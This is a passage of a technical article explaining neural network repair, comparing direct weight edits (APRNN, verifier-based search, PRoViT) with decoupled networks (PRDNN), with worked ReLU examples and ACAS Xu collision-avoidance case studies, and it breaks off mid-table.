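# Repairing neural networks: added patch modules and decoupled layers compared with direct weight edits

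## What repairing a neural network means and how a repair is judged

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it no longer gives a known wrong output, while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. It follows a test, or a mathematical check called formal verification, that reveals an input on which the network violates a requirement. Unlike conventional software, a trained network has no faulty line of code that a programmer can find and rewrite. Its output depends on thousands to billions of numbers called weights, and most weights affect the output for most inputs, so a change that corrects one answer may spoil others.

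### ReLU networks and linear regions

Most research that offers guarantees deals with ReLU networks, which compute their output in layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is on if the result of the sum is positive, in which case it passes through unchanged, and off if it is negative, in which case it becomes 0. Hidden layer i therefore computes V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

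A linear region is a set of inputs that switch on the same hidden units. Within it, the network computes only weighted sums, so it is a single linear function plus a constant. The region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and at each face some hidden unit switches on or off. The slope of the function can change there, but its value does not jump.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a one-input example that is small enough to follow by hand. For x of at least 0 it is

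N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, so N(x) = −x. Above 1 both are on, and N(x) = −x + (x − 1) = −1. The boundary between these two linear regions is at x = 1.

### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

Whether an output is wrong depends on a specification. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) defines a specification as a set of inputs paired with a set of allowed outputs. The network meets the specification if every input in the set produces an allowed output. For a classifier, the allowed outputs might be all those that give the correct class the highest score. A counterexample is an input in the specified set whose output is not allowed. Suppose N must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Then x = 0.9 is a counterexample, because N(0.9) = −0.9, and so is every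 other x in that interval above 0.8.

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves a specification or returns a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is an influential example. It searches for an input that violates the property, using the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU as two variables, the sum going in and the value coming out. The search lets these values temporarily break the ReLU's rule and corrects them as it goes. If one pair needs correcting too often, the program splits the problem into two cases, unit on and unit off. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists. With n units there could be 2^n cases. Far fewer usually suffice, but the search can still take too long. It timed out on one of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tried, which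 they tested on only one network. They also concede that their implementation uses rounded arithmetic, so its results fall short of strict proof.

Point repair corrects a finite set of given inputs, while polytope repair corrects every input in a region with flat faces, which is infinitely many. Repairing only the corners of such a region can leave other inputs in it uncorrected when the region spans several linear regions of the network. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a one-input network whose output has to stay between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3. After a repair of only the two end points, the outputs there are about 0.35 and 0.4, both allowed, but the output at x = 2 is 0.532, which is too high.

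### The collision-avoidance networks

Many repair experiments use networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes seven inputs: the distance and direction of the intruding aircraft, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

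Those scores were originally stored in a lookup table. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that the table took up over 2 GB even after thinning, too much for certified avionics, and train a neural network that approximates it in about a thousandth of the space. A later version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and (discretised) time to loss of separation, which leaves five inputs per network. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. These networks are prototypes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the decision logic as a set of large tables, and presents neural networks as one of several ways to shrink them.

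Repair papers repeatedly use the network N2,9. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that it has 13,350 parameters, though six hidden layers of 50 units, with biases, would have 13,305. It violates property φ8, which requires the network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Katz and colleagues found a counterexample after about eleven hours of computing, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

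Some counterexamples don't need a repair. Another property, φ2, failed on 35 of the networks, but Katz and colleagues accepted the behaviour on reflection because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A repair method will enforce whatever specification it is given, even a bad one.

HCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu whose three inputs are the intruder's two position coordinates and its relative heading. Fu and Li use the HCAS network N1,4, which has five hidden layers of 25 units and around 3,000 parameters. Their specification requires the advisory to be "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and they found 87 linear regions that violate it. They chose HCAS because the rival method they wanted to test could not list the linear regions of a network with five inputs.

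### Why more training is not enough

Katz and colleagues planned to fix the φ8 fault by retraining the network, which means running the original training again with the corrected examples added. Retraining is slow for large networks and needs the original data, which may be private or lost. Fine-tuning takes less computation because it continues training on only a small set of corrected examples. Both methods use gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights to reduce the average error. It does not guarantee that a particular input ends up correct, or that inputs outside the training set keep their old outputs. When it fails, it is unclear whether a repair was impossible or whether another learning rate would have found one.

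Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned N2,9 on points sampled from the region where φ8 applies. Fine-tuning increased the number of sampled points the network got wrong from three to 181. The network also got 650 points wrong in a separate set of 5,466 that had all been correct before. Sotoudeh and Thakur were comparing fine-tuning with their own method and chose the fine-tuning settings after a small manual search, so someone else might well get better results, but even those would not guarantee a correct repair.

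### Two roles of one weight

One could instead try to calculate the new weights directly, but changing a weight in a ReLU network can affect both the slope within a linear region and the position of the region's boundary. In N, for example, changing the inner weight of the second unit from 1 to 2 makes that unit compute ReLU(2x − 1). The slope to the right of the boundary goes from 0 to 1, which may have been the intention. But the boundary also moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5, so inputs between 0.5 and 1 are now in a different linear region.

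| x | N(x), inner weight 1 | N(x), inner weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling. If one holds the input at x = 0.75 and raises the weight from 1, the output stays at −0.75 until the weight reaches 4/3. The unit then switches on, and the output rises as the weight increases further. The output for a fixed input is therefore not a linear function of the weight, so a program that looks for new weights has to consider whether each affected unit will be on or off for each repaired input after the change. If several layers change at once, their weights also multiply one another.

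Restricting the change to one layer removes the products but not the switching. Finding the smallest exact repair of even one layer is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Sotoudeh and Thakur, and Tao and colleagues, both state that one-layer repair is NP-hard and cite *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020). That paper gives the opposite reduction, from one-layer repair to a verification query, which shows how to solve repair with a verifier but leaves open whether repair is hard.

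A short construction shows that repair is at least as hard as verification. It starts with any network M whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and adds a layer in front that takes a single number and passes half of it to each input of M. When that number is 1, every input of M receives 1/2, and changing the new layer's weights by at most 1/2 each can give M any point in its input range. Asking whether a change of that size gives an allowed output for this one input is therefore the same as asking whether M produces an allowed output anywhere in its range. This is the verification problem, which Katz and colleagues showed to be NP-complete. Saelzer and Lange (2021) later fixed some flaws in the proof and found that the hardness already holds for networks with just one layer.

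Practical methods deal with this in three ways. A direct weight edit changes existing weights or biases and keeps the architecture, usually under extra restrictions that make the calculation manageable. A decoupled network has two sets of weights, an activation channel that determines which units are on and a value channel that computes the output. The repair changes only the value channel, so the boundaries do not move. An added module leaves the original weights unchanged and acts only on the faulty inputs. It can be a patch network, whose output is added to the original network's output and is meant to be zero on all other inputs, or a correction that a test outside the network switches on.

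### Drawdown, generalisation and locality

If a provably correct repair method returns a network, that network is correct on the inputs the method was given to repair. Repairs differ mostly in how the repaired networks behave on other inputs.

Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs that the repair was not meant to change. Tao and colleagues define it as the original network's accuracy on a chosen set S minus the repaired network's accuracy on S, so lower is better, and a negative value means that the repair improved accuracy on S. Generalisation is the accuracy gained on faulty inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were not used in the repair. Both measures depend on which inputs the experimenter picks. For φ8, a natural generalisation set consists of further counterexamples. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not construct a generalisation set for a collection of photographs that had nothing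 in common except that image classifiers tend to get them wrong.

Locality is the degree to which the repair leaves the function unchanged away from the faulty inputs. This is stricter than low drawdown, since scores can change without affecting which one is selected. Such changes could matter in ACAS Xu, which, as Julian and colleagues explain, combines the scores of several possible states to allow for sensor error and can also combine scores for several intruders. Perfect locality is impossible if the repaired function must stay continuous, because the correction needs a strip of surrounding inputs over which to fade to zero. Fu and Li therefore require that the function not change on any linear region that does not touch the repaired one, and that any neighbouring region that met the specification before the repair still meet it afterwards.

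There is a trade-off between locality and generalisation. Tao and colleagues include a lookup table as a baseline. It overrides the network's output only on the listed inputs, so it has zero drawdown and zero generalisation.

Several methods look for the smallest change in the weights, on the assumption that a network with nearly the same weights will behave in nearly the same way. Fu and Li object that weight change is a poor proxy for change in the function, and N supports their objection. Raising that one inner weight from 1 to 2 moves the output at x = 100 from −1 to 99. Conversely, replacing ReLU(x − 1) with 0.1 · ReLU(10x − 10) changes the inner weight by 9 but leaves the function unchanged.

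The same thing happens in practice. Goldberger and colleagues took a small digit classifier with 97% accuracy that had been trained to give odd answers on 100 secret images as a mark of ownership. They computed the smallest change to the output layer that would alter all 100 answers, measuring size by the largest change in any single weight. Accuracy fell to about 5%. When they altered only one of the answers, accuracy averaged 87%. Minimising the sum of the weight changes instead raised that average to 94%, but accuracy fell to 56% in the worst case.

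## Editing the original weights in place

A direct weight edit keeps the network's architecture, so the repaired network needs the same memory and time as before, runs in the same software and can go through the same verifier. When Tao and colleagues timed a digit classifier on 10,000 images, it took 0.2 seconds both before and after the repair. Further repairs do not make the network bigger either, which matters most where memory and response time have fixed limits, as in an aircraft.

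Editing the original weights can also change correct outputs, and it is hard to find an edit that is certain to work. The methods below differ mainly in the trade-offs they make to keep the search for an edit manageable.

### Searching for the smallest change with a verifier

Goldberger and colleagues fix the input and use a verifier to search for weights, instead of fixing the weights and searching for an input, as is normally done in verification.

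Their example network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The first output is the first hidden value minus the second, and the second output is the same number with the opposite sign. For the input (3, 4) the hidden values are 0 and 2 and the scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks class 2. Suppose it should pick class 1, and that only the four hidden-layer weights may change, by amounts w₁ to w₄. Since the input is always (3, 4), the hidden units become

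ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

These are ordinary ReLU units with the weight changes as inputs and the old inputs 3 and 4 as weights. The rest of the network stays the same, so a verifier can look for changes between −δ and δ that make the first score at least as high as the second. Any changes it finds are a repair, and if it proves that there are none, no repair of that size exists in this layer. A binary search over δ then finds the smallest change that works, to within a small tolerance.

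Here the smallest δ is 2/7. Setting w₂ and w₄ to −2/7 switches the second unit off, and both scores become 0, a tie that the requirement allows. For class 1 to win outright, the first unit has to switch on, which requires a δ above 5/7. A smallest repair is always at the edge of what the specification permits, so anyone who wants a clear margin has to include it in the specification.

The encoding works for only one layer, since changes in two layers would multiply each other. It also grows with the number of repair points, because each point needs its own copy of the edited layer and everything after it. The verifier has to treat all the copies as one large network, which multiplies the on-or-off cases it may have to consider.

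Editing the output layer avoids this, because no ReLU follows it. If the size of a repair is measured by the largest change in any single weight, finding the smallest repair is a linear program: it minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and fast solvers exist for it. Goldberger and colleagues used this method to alter all 100 secret answers of their digit classifier, which had a single hidden layer of 150 units. When they minimised the sum of the absolute changes instead, they thought that the absolute values ruled out a linear program, so they used a verifier, which handled at most five images at a time. But a linear program can minimise such a sum if each weight change gets its own upper bound and the solver minimises the total of the bounds. Tao and colleagues later included a sum of this kind in their linear program. At least part of the five-image limit therefore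 came from how the problem was encoded. The edits also changed more answers than intended. One that targeted five of the secret answers altered 75 others, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

To enforce a property over a whole region, Goldberger and colleagues edit the network so that it is right on all known counterexamples, run a verifier on the full property, add any new counterexample to the list and repeat. They tried this on an ACAS Xu network in which Katz and colleagues had found a fault, editing only the output layer. The first two rounds each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still verifying the third edit. The counterexamples it had found were far apart, which may be why correcting one did little to fix the others.

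There is a theoretical reason to expect whole regions to be hard to repair. Verification means deciding whether some input breaks the property, while region repair means deciding whether some set of weights makes every input obey it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the version in which at most k parameters may change, each to a value from a finite grid. It places this problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP that consists of "there is a choice such that for all" questions. Its conjecture that the problem is as hard as any in that class is still unproved. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the verifier-based approach to changes in several layers.

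### Fixing which units are on

APRNN, a tool by Tao and colleagues, uses a linear program to find a repair instead of searching for the smallest one possible. Once a layer is chosen, APRNN treats that layer's weights and biases, and the biases of every later layer, as unknowns. The weights of the later layers stay fixed, so no unknown multiplies another.

To keep units from switching on or off, APRNN runs each faulty input through the original network, records which units are on and which are off, and requires them to stay that way. The sum going into a unit must remain at least 0 if the unit was on and negative if it was off. For a given input, each ReLU is then fixed to either pass its input through or return 0, so the output is a linear function of the unknowns. The specification adds linear inequalities on the output, and a solver minimises a combination of the change in the parameters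 and the change in the outputs at the repair points.

Their worked example is a network with one input and three hidden units:

F(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5.

The output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and at x = −0.5. It is actually 0.25 at the first point and −0.25 at the second. APRNN frees the three hidden weights, the three hidden biases and the output bias. Only the first hidden unit is on at either point, so the calculation comes down to its weight a (originally −1), its bias b (originally 0) and the output bias c (originally −0.5):

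- at x = −1.5: −1.5a + b ≥ 0, and −0.1 ≤ 0.5(−1.5a + b) + c ≤ 0.1
- at x = −0.5: −0.5a + b ≥ 0, and −0.1 ≤ 0.5(−0.5a + b) + c ≤ 0.1

Four more inequalities keep the other two units off. The two outputs differ by −0.5a, and the allowed range is only 0.2 wide, so a has to rise from −1 to at least −0.4. At −0.4 the outputs fit only if they are exactly 0.1 and −0.1, which requires 0.5b + c = −0.2. The solver could reach this by raising b by 0.6 or c by 0.3, and it makes the smaller change. The repaired network has a first weight of −0.4 and an output bias of −0.2, and is otherwise unchanged.

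The last column of the table shows the alternative, in which b rises to 0.6 and c stays at −0.5.

| x | Original | APRNN's repair | Raising b instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When x is at least 0, the first unit is off in APRNN's repair, so its new weight has no effect. The new output bias applies to every input, so it raises the output by 0.3 for all these x, however far they are from the two faulty points. At x = 4, for example, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The alternative repair satisfies the same specification without changing the output for any x of 1.5 or more. The solver does not choose it because its weight changes add up to 1.2, compared with 0.9 for APRNN's repair. The objective also counts changes in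 the output, but only at the repair points, where both repairs give the same output.

### From points to polytopes

The same conditions on the units allow APRNN to repair a whole polytope if the user supplies its corners. Suppose a unit in the first layer is on at every corner. The sum going into it is a linear function of the input, so the sum's minimum over the polytope is at a corner, and the unit is on throughout. The same reasoning applies to units that are off, so the first layer's output is linear over the polytope, and the argument repeats for the next layer. If each unit keeps the same state at every corner, the entire network is linear on the polytope, and an output that is correct at the corners is correct throughout.

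A polytope that spans several linear regions initially fails this test. In the example, Tao and colleagues add the requirement that the output lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. The second hidden unit switches on at x = 2, which is why repairing only the end points left an output of 0.532 there. APRNN instead solves two linear programs. The first does not constrain the output and only requires each unit to have the same state at x = 1.5 and x = 3. Its solution changes the second unit to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which moves the boundary from x = 2 to x = 3, and lowers the third unit's weight from 0.5 to about 0.333. The second program then edits the output layer so that the output rises linearly from 0.1 at x = 1.5 to 0.4 at x = 3. The two earlier faulty points and all points between them are also correct.

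Sotoudeh and Thakur decouple the network to keep the boundaries fixed, whereas APRNN deliberately moves them. Moving them also changes the output for inputs outside the polytopes. At x = 4, for example, the output falls from 0.5 to about 0.22.

In a deeper network, APRNN works forwards, solving a program for each layer or group of layers until the whole network is linear on each polytope. It then solves a final program to enforce the specification. Tao and colleagues applied this to the collision-avoidance network N2,9. They divided the input regions of five safety properties, including φ8, into 27,600 simplices (the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles). The repair took 102 seconds, and the resulting network provably satisfies all five properties.

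This result is far stronger than that of the loop Goldberger and colleagues had to stop, but it also severely constrains the network. The repaired network has to be a single linear function on each simplex, and neighbouring simplices share corners, so a unit can change state between them only along the shared face. It is therefore important to know how much of the original advice survives, but Tao and colleagues do not report the drawdown for this repair. They do report it for a smaller repair of 24 boxes in the same network.

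### Repairs that the linear program misses

Every solution of APRNN's linear program is a correct repair, but the program excludes many other correct repairs. If the interval from 1.5 to 3 were the only requirement in the example, lowering the output bias by 0.1 would be enough, because the original output there runs from 0.25 to 0.5. APRNN cannot return this edit because the second unit would still switch on inside the interval, which its constraints do not allow unless the user first splits the interval at 2.

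Sometimes the program has no solution even though a repair exists. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs to the same network: the output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3, and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs lie in one linear region. If they stay in one region, the output at 3 is the average of the other two outputs, so it is at most 0.45 and cannot reach the required 0.5. A repair therefore needs a bend between the points. APRNN lets the user create one by taking an input's on and off states from a different input, called a reference point. With 1.5 as the reference point for 2.5, the second unit has to be off at 2.5 but on at 3 and 3.5, and the program finds a repair. A large network has far too many combinations of states to try them all, so a failure does not show that repair is impossible.

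The conditions are more damaging when the activation function is curved. Hardswish, which some image classifiers use in place of ReLU, is linear only when its input is at most −3 or at least 3. APRNN therefore pushes every affected unit into one of those ranges at every repair point, however far away it was before. Tao and colleagues tested this on a small digit classifier with Hardswish units. Repairing 100 misclassified images lowered its accuracy on ordinary digits by 25 percentage points. With GELU, the function in most transformers, the loss was 42 points. A ReLU network of the same shape lost 1.3 points in a similar repair.

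Polytope repair is also limited by the number of input dimensions. Its running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so each box has a manageable 32 corners. A digit image has 784 pixels. When Tao and colleagues let only 16 of them vary, the box had 65,536 corners and the repair took more than three and a half hours.

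Repairing a list of individual images scales much better. APRNN corrected 50 misclassified photographs at a time in ResNet152, which has 60 million parameters, and in VGG19, which has 144 million. Each repair took between half an hour and just over an hour. In both networks, APRNN edited a layer close to the output, so it had to hold the states of only a few later units constant.

### Repairing only the last layer of a vision transformer

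Curved activation functions are not a problem if only the last layer is edited. For a given image, the last layer receives a fixed list of numbers from the earlier layers, however complicated their calculations are. Exact repair is therefore possible even for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another through many nonlinear steps.

The obvious linear program is still too big. It has an unknown for every weight in the last layer and, for every image, inequalities that put the correct label's score above each of the others. With 2,000 images and the 1,000 standard ImageNet labels, it has about two million constraints. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) reduces the program by changing only the weights that lead to labels in the repair set. All other scores stay unchanged, so the highest of them is known for each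 image, and one inequality per image keeps the correct score above it. If the 2,000 images belong to four labels, about 10,000 constraints are enough.

On the ViT-B/16 transformer, the standard program took 28,115 seconds to repair 700 images and ran out of memory on larger sets. The reduced program took 261 seconds and could also handle thousands of images. Its advantage shrinks as the repair set covers more labels, and disappears if the set covers all of them.

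PRoViT guarantees the correct label for every image in the repair set but not for any other image, and it can fail to find a repair. In a separate test of scale, it handled repair sets with up to 40% of the ImageNet labels. The largest runs in the main experiment covered 10,000 images from 20 labels, all photographs with artificial fog, frost, snow or changed brightness. The larger of the two transformers in those runs, ViT-L/32, has roughly 300 million parameters. The repair lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test set by only 0.02 percentage points and raised its accuracy on other altered photographs with the same 20 labels by 32 points. Nawas and colleagues also tried one round of fine-tuning on the last layer before the linear program. This increased the gain on the altered photographs to 38 points and the loss on the ordinary test set to 0.74 points.

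Nawas and colleagues compare these results with fine-tuning of all layers, which reduced ViT-L/32's accuracy from 77% to about the level of random guessing after 2,000 images. A drop that large suggests badly chosen settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The comparison between architectures is more informative. With 2,000 images from four labels, the linear program lowered accuracy by 0.01 points on ViT-L/32, about one point on VGG19 and more than 11 points on ResNet152. They have no explanation for the difference, so it is hard to predict how well last-layer repair will work on other kinds of network.

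### Bounding the output over a region

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents a method that guarantees a property over a whole polytope, which the user describes by its faces. PRoViT's guarantee covers only a finite list of inputs, and APRNN requires the user to list the polytope's corners. Faces are more practical for images, because a box around a 784-pixel digit image has 2^784 corners but only 1,568 faces.

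Their method allows a unit to switch between on and off within the region. It calculates upper and lower bounds on each unit's value in terms of the unknown weights. Suppose the input x lies between 1.5 and 3 and a first-layer weight w is unknown. The largest possible value of wx is 3w if w is positive and 1.5w if w is negative. The method doesn't need to know the sign of w, because any v that satisfies both v ≥ 3w and v ≥ 1.5w is a valid upper bound, and both inequalities are linear.

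Likewise, the upper bound of a ReLU must be at least 0 and at least the upper bound of the sum going in. This holds whether the unit is on, off, or on for only part of the region. The lower bound, which is cruder, equals the lower bound of the sum multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that must be chosen before the program is solved. In later layers, only the biases can change, as in APRNN. The last constraint keeps the output bounds within the allowed range, so the output stays within that range for every input in the region.

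These bounds can be much wider than the true range because they treat each unit separately. In the network F, for x between 1.5 and 3, the second unit lies between 0 and 1 and the third between 0.75 and 1.5. Even with the best choice of constants, the resulting bounds on the output are −0.25 and 1, while its true range is 0.25 to 0.5. The bounds don't account for the fact that the third unit is highest at x = 3, where the second unit subtracts the most. To fit bounds 1.25 apart into an allowed range of 0.4, the edit has to shrink some weights, although lowering one bias by 0.1 would have been enough. Like APRNN, the method is safe but may change more than necessary.

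Tao and Thakur tested the method on the networks and properties from a 2022 competition for verifiers. In 423 cases a network violated a single property, and the method repaired all of them, taking at most 45 seconds each. Two earlier editing methods, combined with a verifier that checked their results, repaired 185 and 117 within ten minutes per case. When a network had to satisfy all of its properties at once, the method succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The competition does not supply the data needed to measure accuracy, and a network that returns the same harmless output for every input could satisfy many safety properties. The results therefore show that the method enforces properties quickly, but not how useful the edited networks are.

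Two further experiments did measure accuracy. One used an image classifier with 51.9 million parameters and 50 foggy images that it got wrong. After the edit it classified all 50 correctly, even if every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of its range. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 28.9% to 28.2%, but the share of them for which a verifier could prove the same robustness fell from 20.5% to 16.8%. The other experiment used a 12-layer BERT transformer that classified sentences as positive or negative. The edit made it provably robust to tiny changes in the numbers that represent 66 sentences, though it was already robust on 60 of them, and accuracy fell by about half a point. For networks of this size, the method can freeze the early layers and edit only the last few.

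### Provable edits in 2025 and 2026

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) combines these ideas and extends them to fairness. For each input in a given list, it bounds the values that reach the last layer across all inputs that count as similar to that one. It then solves for the smallest total change to the last layer that removes the unfair treatment. The edit is as simple as PRoViT's, but its guarantee covers sets of inputs instead of single ones. A separate step adjusts the earlier layers.

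In a two-class network, the last layer has few weights, so a long list of corrections can over-constrain it. *WARP* (2026) therefore edits a layer just before the classifier in transformers that process text. A nonlinear function follows this layer, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation around the current weights. The resulting optimization problem has one set of constraints for the inputs to correct and another for inputs whose answers must not change. In the example above, a constraint of the second kind at x = 4 would have ruled out the rise of 0.3. Such constraints protect only the listed inputs. The linear approximation is also accurate only for small changes, so a solution does not prove that the edited network meets the constraints. For a finite list, running the edited network on every input checks this.

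In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) place hard limits on a network's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input. Such limits can be a safety requirement for a control system, where a small change in a sensor reading should not cause a large response. They tested the method on ResNet image classifiers and the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

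Many other direct edits do not guarantee that the edited network will satisfy the desired property. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) explains that heuristic methods use gradients, activation values or causal models to find the units most responsible for an error, and then change those units. These methods cannot handle a property that covers infinitely many inputs.

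Rounding can undermine the guarantee behind a provable edit. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. In APRNN's example, the repaired outputs are exactly 0.1 and −0.1, the limits of the specification, so even a tiny rounding error could violate it. A slightly stricter specification would absorb such errors. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) avoids them by giving its solver the stored weights as exact fractions. It checks the edit in a separate step. After an edit meant to remove one skill and preserve another, the solver searches the relevant input regions for violations, and a proof that none exists serves as the certificate. So far, this method covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

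## Separating the activation channel from the value channel

APRNN makes repair a linear program by preventing units from switching on or off at the repair points. Sotoudeh and Thakur's PRDNN instead changes the architecture so that editing the repaired weights cannot switch any unit on or off at any input.

A decoupled network consists of two copies of the original network that run on the same input. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The value channel has its own weights and biases and computes the output. Each hidden unit in the value channel returns its own sum unchanged, even if negative, when the matching unit in the activation channel is on, and returns 0 when that unit is off.

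With W_i and B_i for the original weights and biases, and W′_i and B′_i for those of the value channel, layer i computes

A_i = ReLU(W_i A_(i−1) + B_i)

V_i = D_i (W′_i V_(i−1) + B′_i).

Here D_i sets a unit's value-channel sum to 0 if the unit is off in the activation channel and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Both channels start from the input, so A_0 = V_0 = x. If a unit's sum is −1 in the value channel and 1 in the activation channel, the unit returns −1, where an ordinary ReLU would return 0. If its sum is 5 in the value channel and −1 in the activation channel, it returns 0.

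The construction also works for curved activation functions, where the value unit uses the tangent line to the curve at its partner's sum. For tanh with a partner's sum of −1, the line is −0.762 + 0.420(s + 1), where s is the unit's own sum. The line and the curve agree at s = −1, but at s = −0.5 the line gives −0.552, while tanh gives −0.462.

Earlier work had separated the two roles less completely. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) splits each unit into a gate, which decides whether the output is 0, and a separate set of linear weights. But in a network with several such layers, each gate reads the previous layer's output, so changing an early layer's linear weights can still switch later gates. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, kept the gates separate through the whole network but changed only one weight at a time.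 Their program finds the single change that satisfies the most constraints, applies it and repeats. In tests on three kinds of odd advice from an ACAS Xu network, a handful of weight changes raised the share of satisfied constraints from 99.6% to 99.994%, from 99.6% to 99.98% and from 88.5% to 97%. PRDNN changes a whole layer at once and either satisfies every constraint or reports failure.

### Why a value edit is easier to calculate

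The repair starts from a decoupled copy that computes exactly the same function as the original network. Any network can be copied this way by giving both channels its original weights. The two channels receive the same input, so they compute the same sums in the first layer. Positive sums pass through unchanged in both channels and all others become 0, so the first layer's values also match. The same argument applies to each later layer. It also holds for a curved activation function, because a tangent line equals the curve at the point where it touches it.

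Now suppose that the input is fixed and the weights and biases of one value layer change. The activation channel does not read anything from the value channel, so every unit stays on or off as before. The values entering the edited layer also stay the same. The layer multiplies those fixed values by the new weights and adds the new biases, so its sums are linear in the changes. Each later layer multiplies by fixed weights, adds fixed biases and sets a fixed selection of units to 0, all of which preserves linearity. If Δ is the list of changes, the new output is therefore exactly

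N(x) + J_x Δ,

where J_x is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on each output at the input x. Training software can compute J_x by differentiation.

In an ordinary network, the same formula is only an approximation for small changes. *WARP*, which edits an inner layer of a transformer in place, therefore repeatedly solves its program and recalculates the approximation around the new weights until the true outputs are correct. PRDNN needs only one pass, but its formula fails if two value layers change together, because their changes multiply each other.

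Editing the value channel also leaves the linear regions where they were. Within one linear region of the original network, the same units are on for every input, so the value channel applies the same weighted sums throughout the region and is linear there, whatever its weights are. An edit can change the slope in each region, and might give two neighbouring regions the same slope, but it cannot create or move a boundary.

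### The linear program for points

The specification for a repair point x is a set of linear inequalities on the output y, which one can write as A y ≤ b. Substituting the formula for the new output gives

A J_x Δ ≤ b − A N(x).

Everything here except Δ is known before the repair starts. PRDNN collects these inequalities for all the repair points and passes them to a solver, which minimises either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. The program has one unknown for every weight in the chosen layer, and solvers handle such programs in polynomial time. Repairing one layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard, but PRDNN avoids this difficulty because the weights it changes no longer control the units' activation.

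For the network N, Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The original outputs are −0.5 and −1. Let p be the change to the inner weight of the first unit, q the change to the inner weight of the second unit and r the change to the second unit's bias. Only the first unit is on at 0.5, and both are on at 1.5, so the requirements are

- at x = 0.5: −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5p ≤ −0.8
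- at x = 1.5: −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r ≤ 0.

The first line requires p to be at least 0.6. With p = 0.6, the second line requires 1.5q + r to be at least 1.7. Raising q increases this sum 1.5 times as much as raising r by the same amount, so the smallest total change is p = 0.6, q = 1.133 and r = 0. The two value weights become 1.6 and 2.133, and the outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, as required.

The same numbers do not work in the ordinary network. With an inner weight of 2.133, the second unit switches on at x = 0.469 instead of x = 1. At x = 0.5, it therefore adds 0.067 to the output, giving −0.733, which misses the target.

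An ordinary edit can still meet both targets by setting the weights to 1.6 and 2.2 and the second unit's bias to −1.1, so that this unit switches on exactly at 0.5. The changes add up to 1.9, slightly more than the decoupled repair's 1.733. APRNN's constraints lead to this solution if only the hidden layer may change and the solver minimises the sum of the changes.

| x | Original N | Decoupled repair | Same numbers in the ordinary network | Ordinary repair |
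|---|---|---|---|---|
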